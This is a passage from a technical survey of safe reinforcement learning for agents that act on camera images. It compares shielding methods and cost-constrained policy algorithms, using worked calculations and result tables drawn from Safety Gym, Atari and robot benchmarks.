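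PPO alone has no safety mechanism, so the comparison does not show whether the monitor is better than a learned certificate or a cost limit. The vision problem was also easy because the objects had a constant size and the detector was trained on pictures of those same objects. A detector used on real streets has to recognise cars and people that were not in its training images.

### How rare detection errors add up

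On a harder vision problem, the detector will sometimes be wrong by more than ε. If this happens with probability p in each frame, and errors in different frames are independent, the probability of at least one such error in T frames is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. An episode of 1,000 frames lasts about 67 seconds at 15 frames per second.

| Errors per frame | Chance of an error in 1,000 frames |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |
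| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |

A detector that is right in 99.9% of frames therefore violates the theorem's assumption in most episodes. A violation need not cause a crash, because an obstacle that appears too close only makes the monitor more cautious, and an error far from any obstacle may not matter.

The independence assumption is rarely realistic, because glare or an unfamiliar object can mislead a detector for many frames in a row. If errors still affect 1 frame in 1,000 but come in runs of ten, only about 10% of episodes contain an error. However, each run lasts two thirds of a second, and a car at 8 m/s travels more than 5 m in that time. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of an error in an episode is at most T·p, which is 1% for the last row of the table.

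### Tracking every state the agent might be in

A shield can also work when observations don't identify the exact state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that tracks the set of all states consistent with the agent's past actions and observations. After each action, the shield updates this set to the possible next states that match the new observation.

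A set of possible states can be unsafe even if each state in it is safe on its own. Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right half of the road, and the car is too close to stop. The car could steer around the obstacle if its sensors showed which half was blocked, but no single action is safe in both cases. The shield therefore solves the game for sets of states and keeps the agent out of such situations.

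The symbolic model only has to list which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The shield can still avoid unsafe states if the model includes transitions that never occur, as long as it omits none that do.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds, with symbolic observations and no images. An agent without a shield averaged 3,153 violations per world in 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent had none. Agents that received the set of possible states as an extra input, but had no shield, often learned faster but still acted unsafely. After 1,000 episodes, removing the shield suddenly led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27.

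This approach works poorly with cameras. A neural network can occasionally mistake almost any scene for another, so if the model includes every possible mistake, an observation rules out almost no states. The set of possible states therefore stays large, and the shield blocks nearly every action.

### Using the vision system's error rates

Scarbro and colleagues make the set of possible states smaller by letting it occasionally omit the true one. Their vision network outputs this set, which is calibrated on held-out images to include the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

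The researchers trained and calibrated the network on 5,500 camera images of a simulated wheeled robot following the centre line of an airport taxiway. The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. They then measured the network's errors on test images and computed the probability of failure from those error rates.

The calibrated shield generally led to fewer failures than one that used only the network's most likely state. At 95% coverage, the robot also completed more runs in some settings. At 99% and above, the sets of possible states were often so large that no single action was allowed in every state, and the robot was very likely to get stuck. Even at 95% coverage, a set is likely to omit the true state at some point in a run. If errors are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 sets is 79%. Scarbro and colleagues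 leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work, partly because the shield changes which states the robot visits, so the calibration images may no longer be representative.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep probabilities instead of sets. They estimate from labelled data how often the vision system gives each reading in each state, and use a range for each rate to allow for the limited data. Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a clear road and a blocked one. The shield starts with a 40–60% probability that the road is clear. The vision system reports "clear" for 70–90% of clear roads and 20–40% of blocked ones. After one such report, the lowest possible probability that the road is clear is

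0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. The shield uses the lower figure. If driving on is safe only on a clear road, it allows this at a required probability of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

This shield guarantees a minimum level of safety over a fixed number of steps, with high confidence in the estimated ranges. The guarantee assumes that the motion model is exact. The calculation is practical only for small models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee. One of the four test problems represents an aircraft that taxis by camera, but the shield's model contains only the vision system's error rates, not images.

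The method also treats each reading as independent evidence about the state. If the system mistakes a blocked road for a clear one 10% of the time, independence implies that three such mistakes in a row have a probability of 0.1%. If the mistakes come from persistent glare, the probability of three in a row is still near 10%, but the shield assigns a higher probability to the road being clear after each wrong reading.

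A probabilistic logic shield makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduces it with a car that has to detect obstacles from noisy visual input. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) explains, the shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose the policy would drive on with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and the detector gives an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. Driving on is then safe with probability 0.2, and braking is always safe. The products are 0.14 and 0.3, so the shielded policy drives on 32% of the time. This reweighting makes training smoother, but the car can still choose the dangerous action.

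### Shields for uncertain models

Even with a perfect vision system, the shield would still need a correct model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's probabilities from data and protects against the worst values that the data allow. Suppose the car's brakes have worked in all 100 tests. The simplest estimate of their failure rate is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. At distance 4 and speed 1, accelerating then has a worst-case crash risk of 7.1%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case risk falls to 0.7%.

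Their shield also limits the risk of the whole run rather than of each action separately. It starts with a budget for the probability of a violation and permits only choices whose expected worst-case risk is within the remaining budget. With a budget of 5% after the 100 brake tests, the car in this state could accelerate with a probability of at most about 70%.

The researchers tested the shield on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields that used the simplest estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields' caution reduced reward, but by less as the data grew. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. The shield received the abstract state directly, so none of the tests involved interpreting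 images.

### Shields that limit speed and acceleration

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that limit how fast a position changes. A car might have to respect a speed limit and also avoid braking so hard that it injures the passengers. The shield calculates these quantities from successive positions s, recorded Δt apart:

speed = (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)/Δt

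acceleration = (sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂)/Δt²

To check an action, the shield combines stored positions with each possible next position. Cano and colleagues prove that two stored positions are enough for a limit on acceleration and three for a limit on its rate of change, and that in general fewer are not enough. They also shorten the computation by solving the simpler limits first and discarding every sequence of positions that violates them. On a 20 by 20 grid with five limits, this reduced the computation time from 53 seconds to 2.5 seconds. The reduction was smaller when the simpler limits ruled out few sequences.

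The tests used a simulated car, and the shield received its exact position. These formulas would magnify detection errors if the positions came from a camera. At 15 frames per second, an error of up to 5 cm in each position can change the calculated speed by as much as 1.5 m/s and the calculated acceleration by as much as 45 m/s², which is more than ten times the deceleration of the car in the earlier examples under full braking.

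## Shields that simulate ahead in a learned world model

A classical shield needs a hand-written model, but for an agent that acts on images, a learned world model can replace the hand-written one. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures in the world model. If too large a share of them contain a violation, a backup policy acts instead.

The idea grew out of bounded prescience shielding, a 2021 method for Atari games. That shield looked ahead by running the game's own program, so its predictions were exact, but a robot in the real world has no such program. Looking even five steps ahead also took a lot of computation, because in the worst case the shield had to try every sequence of actions.

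### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the game program with an RSSM. They added a failure classifier, which they call a violation predictor, and trained it on labels that the environment supplies at every step. To check a proposed action, the shield does the following:

1. It applies the action in the world model, starting from the current latent state.
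2. It lets the agent's own policy choose the later actions, with a little random noise, up to a fixed horizon.
3. It repeats this, for example 20 times, and computes the share of futures with at least one unsafe state.
4. If the share exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until one looks safe. If none does, the agent acts at random.

With 20 futures and a threshold of 0.125, the shield blocks an action if at least three futures are unsafe. Since the policy chooses the later actions, the shield simulates futures that the agent is likely to bring about.

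A shield with an untrained world model can stop the agent from exploring. If the violation predictor initially classifies every state as unsafe, the agent never collects the images that would correct the predictor. He and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually. In their grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and always on after 30 episodes. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained with this schedule earned consistently more reward than agents with a shield from the start. The agent also receives a penalty whenever the shield intervenes, which teaches the policy to stop proposing actions that the shield would block.

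In the grid world, the agent sees 64 by 64 images and has to reach targets without entering red squares. In the second task, a car has to approach the edge of a cliff quickly without going over, and its controls sometimes stick. The agent in this task receives the distance and speed as numbers, so only the grid world tests vision. The table compares latent shielding to using no shield and to using a bounded prescience shield, which has the exact simulator. Each cell gives test reward, violations per test episode and total violations in training.

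| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 13,148 / 2.25 / 2,306 | 15,067 / 0.30 / 1,262 | 12,468 / 0 / 0 |
| New grid each episode | 6,825 / 33.7 / 15,309 | 8,084 / 4.5 / 14,018 | 1,938 / 0 / 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 10.8 / 0 / 90 | 8.6 / 0 / 58 | 10.5 / 0 / 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 6.6 / 0.54 / 158 | 8.1 / 0.18 / 92 | 7.1 / 0.22 / 80 |

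On both grids, the latent shield reduced test violations by about 87% and increased reward. During training on the changing grids, however, violations fell by only 8%, less than the variation between runs. On the easier cliff task, the unshielded agent had no test violations, and the shielded agent earned a fifth less reward.

### How far ahead the shield has to look

The shield in the grid world looked only two steps ahead. That works for an agent that can stop at once, but not for the car approaching a wall. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s, and its policy always coasts. Two half-second steps cover 8 m, so the simulation shows no crash and the shield lets the car coast. Half a second later, the simulation shows the crash, but the car is 6 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop, even at full braking. With a three-step horizon, the simulation covers 12 m, so it shows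 the crash while the car can still stop 2 m short of the wall.

Longer simulations are less accurate because each predicted step adds error to the next. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, address this with a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of violations from a given latent state. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a robot into a vat of acid. A shield that looks two squares ahead lets the robot step onto the belt, because the acid is farther away. A cost critic can learn that squares on the belt lead to acid, so the shield does not have to simulate the whole ride.

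Goodall and Belardinelli developed this into approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which uses DreamerV3 as its world model. For each proposed action, AMBS imagines 512 futures of 15 steps, in which the task policy chooses all later actions. The cost critic extends the check to 30 steps. With C as the cost of a violation and γ as the discount factor, a future counts as safe if

predicted cost of the imagined steps + critic's estimate at the last step < γ²⁹ · C

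The right side is the cost of a single violation at step 30, which is about 9.2 for C = 10 and γ = 0.997. A violation within the 15 imagined steps costs at least 9.6, so the future counts as unsafe. The critic is less sensitive because it estimates an average. If the task policy would later commit a violation half the time, the critic's estimate is at most 5 and the future still counts as safe. Beyond step 15, the check therefore detects only violations that are nearly certain.

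When the check fails, a learned backup policy takes over. It trains inside the world model like the task policy, but it minimises expected cost and ignores reward. An engineer who already has a reliable backup, such as full braking, can use that instead.

### How many futures are enough

The share of safe futures in a sample is only an estimate of the true probability of staying safe. Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, to bound the error. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, the shield needs m futures, where

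m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires ln(40)/0.02, or 185, simulated futures. This number does not depend on image size or the length of the futures, but it grows quickly with precision. An error of at most 0.01 would require 18,445 futures.

The shield also has to allow for this error. AMBS aims for at least a 90% chance of staying safe and assumes an estimation error of up to 9 percentage points, so it accepts an action only if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe. With 512 futures, at most five can be unsafe.

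This bound assumes that the simulator is exact. If a learned world model never predicts a crash, all 185 futures will be safe, whatever the real danger. A second bound allows for model error by reserving half of ε for it. The sampling error then has to be twice as small, which takes four times as many futures:

m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

The number of simulated futures needed rises from 185 to 738. The bound also requires a very accurate world model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) proves a version in which the model's probability for any event in the next step may be wrong by at most ε/(2n), where n is the number of steps. For ε = 0.1 and 30 steps, that is 1 in 600. A model that leaves out a 1-in-600 crash risk at every step underestimates the total risk over 30 steps by 4.9%, which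 is just within the half of ε reserved for model error. The 2023 version allowed an error of 1 in 300 per step, which can add up to 9.5% and leave almost no room for sampling error.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this assumption is strong and may hold only once the agent has explored thoroughly. They argue that training DreamerV3 helps to satisfy it, because training moves the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's. But the 2024 theorem requires the KL divergence at each step to be at most ε²/(2n²), or about 0.000006 nats in this example, whereas DreamerV3's loss stays constant once the divergence falls below 1 nat. The divergence between latent states is only an upper limit on the divergence between physical states, so the model might still predict the physical state accurately enough, but the training loss cannot be used to check this.

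The experiments also used fewer futures than the second bound requires. For ε = 0.09 and the 99% confidence listed in the 2024 paper, an exact model requires 328 futures and a learned model requires 1,309. With the 512 futures used in the experiments, the second bound gives only 75% confidence, even if the model meets the accuracy condition.

### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with safety rules written by experts. In the racing game Enduro, the agent must not crash. In the submarine game Seaquest, it must avoid hits, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a rescued diver on board. The comparison includes plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3-Lag, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, and IQN, a strong Atari agent with no world model or safety mechanism. Each agent trained once per game, for 10 million steps. The cells give the best score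 in any episode and the total violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3-Lag | AMBS | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 / 18,745 | 19,832 / 16,802 | 44,467 / 12,638 | 9,959 / 24,462 |
| DoubleDunk | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 359,018 | 24 / 66,248 | 24 / 188,363 |
| Enduro | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,365 / 174,217 | 2,367 / 132,147 | 2,375 / 129,012 |
| KungFuMaster | 97,000 / 427,476 | 97,200 / 567,559 | 117,200 / 10,936 | 51,600 / 284,909 |
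| Seaquest | 4,860 / 73,641 | 1,940 / 64,679 | 145,550 / 40,147 | 34,150 / 53,516 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS reduced violations by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (KungFuMaster), and its scores were similar or much higher. The higher scores probably reflect the choice of games. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine that avoids hits and keeps its oxygen also survives longer and scores more. On Enduro, IQN had slightly fewer violations than AMBS, and Rainbow had fewer still (108,000), though neither agent uses a world model. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation for this. Even in its best game, AMBS had more than 10,000 violations, partly because the world model, critic and backup policy all have to learn from scratch.

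### Safety Gym, where the shortest route is unsafe

In Safety Gym, the fastest route to a goal often crosses a hazard, so reward and safety conflict. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 paper tests AMBS there with 64 by 64 images from the robot's own viewpoint. Unmodified AMBS gave very uneven returns. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that each time the backup policy braked, the task policy headed for the hazard again, because it had learned only from reward.

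They therefore gave the task policy safety information during training, in one of three ways. The simplest, a penalty critic, subtracts expected future cost from expected reward. The other two keep this penalty and also reduce the credit for reward earned unsafely. One reduces it for actions that make it harder for the backup policy to stay safe, and the other reduces it for whole imagined futures that contain a violation. The table compares the penalty-critic version with DreamerV3-Lag, with averages over five runs and 95% confidence intervals.

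| Task | Return, AMBS | Violations, AMBS | Return, DreamerV3-Lag | Violations, DreamerV3-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (1 million steps) | 17.3 ± 3.3 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 19.2 ± 0.9 | 24,996 ± 6,627 |
| PointGoal2 (1.5 million steps) | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 15.8 ± 1.8 | 52,157 ± 6,151 |
| CarGoal1 (1 million steps) | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 11.2 ± 4.1 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |

AMBS reduced violations by 43% to 63%, but its return was 10% to 33% lower. On PointGoal2, every method was still improving when training stopped, so part of the difference in return reflects slower learning. The AMBS agents combined the shield with a penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the shield's effect.

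In a longer run of 10 million steps on PointGoal1, the penalty-critic version became unstable and ended with a return of 16.6. The two more elaborate versions reached 19.5 and 18.7, close to DreamerV3-Lag's 19.7.

### Simulating the backup policy instead of the task policy

AMBS checks the outcome of leaving the task policy in control, even though the backup policy could still step in later. This can make the shield intervene far too early. If the car's policy always coasts at 8 m/s, 30 half-second steps cover 120 m, so the shield takes over 120 m from the wall. The car could safely coast until it was about 12 m away, since another half-second step would leave exactly the 8 m it needs to stop.

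The shield in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action if the risk of a violation is small enough. This estimates whether the backup policy can still prevent failure after the action, which is also the purpose of a safety value function.

RECREG also handles rules about sequences of events. One of its Seaquest rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single screen image can't show whether the submarine has broken this rule, because that depends on when it picked up the diver. For small environments, RECREG adds a counter to the state, implemented as a 31-state automaton. The image-based version has no explicit counter, so when DreamerV3 is trained to predict violations of the rule, it has to learn to track the elapsed time in its latent state.

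To limit the risk of a whole run, RECREG gives each step a risk allowance. If the allowances add up to at most 5%, for example, the task policy's accepted actions add at most 5% to the risk of the run. An even split over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step. To confirm a risk this low with 95% confidence, the shield would need to sample about 60,000 futures for every action and find no violations. The guarantee is therefore more practical in small environments, where the shield can calculate the risk exactly. RECREG also assumes that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps, as it does for a car that can no longer stop.

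In small environments with exact states, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly in the larger of these environments. The image-based version was tested on Seaquest and Safety Gym. On Seaquest, it earned more reward than DreamerV3, DreamerV3-Lag and AMBS under both rules tested, with a low violation rate. Even plain DreamerV3 had few violations of the rule about hits, oxygen and divers, since following that rule is also a good way to play the game.

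### Simulation compared with a learned value

A latent safety filter does most of its computation during training, so at run time it needs only one quick evaluation of its critic. A simulating shield has to run new simulations before every action. AMBS simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, or 7,680 predicted steps, for each decision. A graphics processor can compute the futures in parallel, but it has to compute the 15 steps within each future in sequence.

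Simulating ahead takes more computation, but it always uses the current task policy, whereas a critic trained on an older policy may be out of date. He et al. add that the decoder can turn an imagined accident into pictures, so people can see why the shield intervened. The main disadvantage is that a simulation stops at a finite horizon, while a safety value function has no fixed horizon.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep the run-time check but drop the simulation. Their agent adapts to a new task by using its history of actions, rewards and costs as input, while its network weights stay fixed. Several critics estimate the total future cost of each candidate action from a latent state, and the shield uses the highest estimate. The barrier is

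b = remaining cost budget − predicted future cost

The learned dynamics model helps shape the latent state during training but isn't used to choose actions. If an action has b below zero, the shield multiplies its weight by eᵇ rather than blocking it. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the policy is equally likely to choose an action with a predicted cost of 2 or one with a predicted cost of 5. The second action has b = −2, so its weight falls to 0.14 and the agent chooses it about 12% of the time. Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how much the barrier can fall in one step. This limit depends on the errors of the critic and the dynamics model. They don't claim that the running system is safe, because the agent can still choose actions that exceed the budget.

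The method was not tested on images. Its encoder receives the current state and the history, and in the five tasks the agent either navigates without range sensors or controls a simulated robot that has to run at a target speed. Adding the shield to an agent lowered average cost on the four-legged Ant task from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised return from 248 to 324. On HalfCheetah, it lowered cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell, from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues attribute the agent's caution on HalfCheetah to the dynamics model, whose prediction errors were largest on that task.

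## Policies trained under a cost limit from images

A constrained policy runs without a shield or filter, so its safety depends entirely on what it learned in training.

### How a multiplier turns the limit into a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) poses the problem

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c its expected total cost and d the limit. Most algorithms solve a different problem with the same answer:

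max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d) ]

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) explains why the answers agree. If a policy meets the limit, the expression in brackets is smallest at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ lowers the expression without bound, so that policy cannot be the best.

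In practice, training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ·(J_c − d))

With d = 25 and a step size μ of 0.01, a cost of 65 per episode raises λ by 0.40. At λ = 0, a shortcut through a hazard is worth taking if it gains any extra reward. At λ = 0.40, one step in the hazard has to gain more than 0.40 of extra reward. The table shows an invented training run that starts with λ = 0.

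| Cost per episode | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 55 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 40 | +0.15 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 15 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | +0.05 | 0.45 |

The multiplier λ adds up past excesses over the limit, so it lags behind the policy. It peaks only when the cost has already come down to the limit. The large penalty then drives the cost far below 25 and lowers the reward. Meanwhile λ falls, the penalty for violations shrinks, and the cost climbs back over the limit. A smaller μ slows these swings but also leaves the agent above the limit for longer at the start.

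A PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, reacts sooner. It adds one term for the current excess and another for any rise since the last episode. If both terms have a weight of 0.01, λ is 0.80 instead of 0.40 in the first row, 0.55 instead of 0.70 when the cost has fallen to 10, and 0.65 instead of 0.45 in the last row, where the cost is rising.

As and colleagues use another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the penalty:

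penalty = λ·(J_c − d) + (μ/2)·(J_c − d)²

The slope of this penalty with respect to cost is λ + μ·(J_c − d), which is the value λ will have after its next update. Training therefore applies the new weight on cost immediately.

### What a compliant policy may still do

A policy complies if its average cost per episode is at most the limit d, whatever it does at any single step. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, the share of episodes with at least one violation cannot exceed the average cost. A limit of 0.05 then means at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, while a limit of 2 allows violations in every episode.

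Researchers also have to estimate the average cost from a sample of episodes. A policy could meet a limit of 25 on average but have all its violations in about one episode in 40, at random. An evaluation over ten episodes, a common number in this literature, would include none of the bad episodes 78% of the time, and the measured cost would then be zero. With 128 episodes, that chance falls to 4%.

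### LAMBDA: pessimism about cost

The first of three well-known methods for images is LAMBDA, which As and colleagues published in January 2022. It learns an RSSM from 64 by 64 images and trains the policy on 15-step sequences that this model generates. A policy trained this way can exploit the model's errors, for example by driving through a hazard that the model fails to predict. LAMBDA therefore keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights instead of a single set. It samples five versions of the model, runs the policy in each, and uses the highest of the five cost estimates.

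If the five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31, the average is 19.2, which is within the limit of 25. But LAMBDA uses the highest estimate, 31, so the penalty rises. It also uses the highest estimate for reward, which encourages the agent to try behaviour that might earn a high reward. A variant that averaged over the models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to solve PointButton1.

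The table shows LAMBDA's results on the six SG6 tasks with a limit of 25.

| Task | Training steps | Reward | Cost return | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
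| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

Every final policy met the limit, but during training the agent exceeded the corresponding rate of 0.025 on five of the six tasks. A cost regret of 0.046 over two million steps means about 92,000 violations. As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question.

"Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models" compares LAMBDA with three algorithms that have no world model. Their agents sensed objects through Safety Gym's simulated lidar and trained for ten million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. None of the three met the cost limit on all six tasks, and CPO exceeded it on every one. On PointGoal2, LAMBDA earned 90% of the reward of an unconstrained PPO agent, while CPO, which earned the most reward of the three, reached 31%.

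On PointPush1, LAMBDA hardly learned to push the box, which hides the goal while the robot pushes it. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. The earlier failure was therefore due to the camera's blocked view, not the cost limit. The comparison algorithms did not have this problem because they used simulated lidar, which sees through objects.

### Safe-SLAC: a safety critic on the latent state

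In October 2022, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, presented a simpler method, Safe-SLAC. It also learns a latent state that predicts the next image, the reward and the cost, but it trains the policy on recorded experience instead of imagined sequences. Two critics read the latent state z. One estimates future reward, Q_r, and the other, the safety critic, estimates future cost, Q_c. The policy learns to minimise

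λ·Q_c(z, a) − Q_r(z, a)

plus a term that keeps its actions varied.

The safety critic learns by the usual rule of adding the current cost to the estimate for the next step, so it predicts an average total cost, unlike a safety value function, which tracks the worst margin. Hogewind and colleagues first considered using the critic's estimates to update λ as well, but its errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. Safe-SLAC therefore updates λ from the real cost of each training episode.

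In three runs per task, Safe-SLAC met the cost limit of 25 on every SG6 task except DoggoGoal1, where it went slightly over. Tripling the learning rate of λ reduced both cost and reward there. Safe-SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA and then kept improving. It failed on PointPush1 too. Training for a million steps on PointGoal1 took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

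Hogewind and colleagues consider it a weakness that LAMBDA's cost stays below the limit, because a policy whose cost reached the limit might earn more reward. Letting the cost reach the limit makes sense if the designer chose 25 because 25 violations are acceptable, but Safety Gym's limit of 25 is only a convention.

### SafeDreamer: a limit close to zero

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, lowered the limit from 25 to 2. Their method adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3 and comes in three versions. The simplest has no multiplier and plans before every action:

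1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each in the world model.
2. It scales each predicted cost up to a full episode and accepts the sequence if the result is below the limit.
3. If enough sequences pass, it ranks them by reward. Otherwise it ranks all sequences by cost, lowest first.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones. After six rounds, the agent carries out the first action of a sequence sampled from the final distribution.

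The scaling in the second step makes the test much stricter than it looks from the limit alone. One predicted violation in 15 steps corresponds to about 67 in an episode of 1,000, far above the limit of 2. A sequence passes only if it contains practically no predicted violation, so the planner comes close to enforcing a state-wise constraint within its short horizon. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states, so no sequence would pass with a limit of zero.

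The planner does not account for hazards beyond its horizon. A second version therefore subtracts λ times the critic's estimate of long-term cost when it ranks the accepted sequences, and adjusts λ with a PID controller. The third version, BSRP-Lag, uses the augmented Lagrangian to train an ordinary policy inside the world model. It makes decisions faster because it does not plan at run time.

SafeDreamer tests its agents on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs of two million steps on each. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. Planning earned more reward than BSRP-Lag among the moving obstacles of PointButton1, but BSRP-Lag did better on PointPush1, where the robot has to learn to wedge itself into a gap in the box.

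Several things besides the safety method could explain the gap between SafeDreamer and LAMBDA. SafeDreamer builds on a newer world model. The world model's design matters, because SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost changed greatly when Huang and colleagues changed the size of the latent state or the image reconstruction loss. They also ran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2, although its designers had used 25. All agents in this comparison had a rear camera as well as a front one, so their scores are not comparable with those from the original single-camera tasks.

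### Beyond coloured shapes on a plane

Safety Gym's images show simple geometric shapes. *Safety-Gymnasium* adds vision-only tasks with more realistic scenery, and agents can receive colour images with or without depth. In one of these tasks, FormulaOne, a robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to reach a goal without touching barriers or fences. Huang and colleagues tested BSRP-Lag on the first level of FormulaOne and on Car-Racing, an older game seen from above, where they assigned a cost to every step in which a wheel skidded.

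| Task | Reward, DreamerV3 | Cost, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |

Training for safety reduced the reward only slightly on Car-Racing, but by a fifth on FormulaOne. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the agent reached its destination in all ten test drives, on the same road it had trained on. Its average cost was 2.2 per drive, where each unit is a step spent in a collision or off the road. That is too high to call "nearly zero" in traffic, though the description would fit if the hazards were only painted.

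In 2025, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy published HASARD, a benchmark whose hazards are even less like painted markings. Its agents learn from images in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. HASARD has richer scenes than Safety Gym but does not simulate the physics of a robot's body.

### CRAX: half a billion steps

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of the whole approach. It consists of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and runs entirely on a graphics processor. It simulates about a million steps per second on two of the three tasks that the researchers timed. This speed let them train every agent for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting, and evaluate it over 128 episodes.

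They first compared seven constrained algorithms and plain PPO on exact numerical input, including lidar. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level. An agent wins if it earns the highest reward among those that met the limit of 25.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Wins | Met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
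| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price with a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the agent's input | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while the agent breaks the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits expected cost in each small policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward within the limit, and cost otherwise | 3 | 58% |

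The basic multiplier method met the cost limit most often but earned little reward. The ranking is not settled, because changing one general PPO setting, the limit on the size of each policy update, raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on the pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS.

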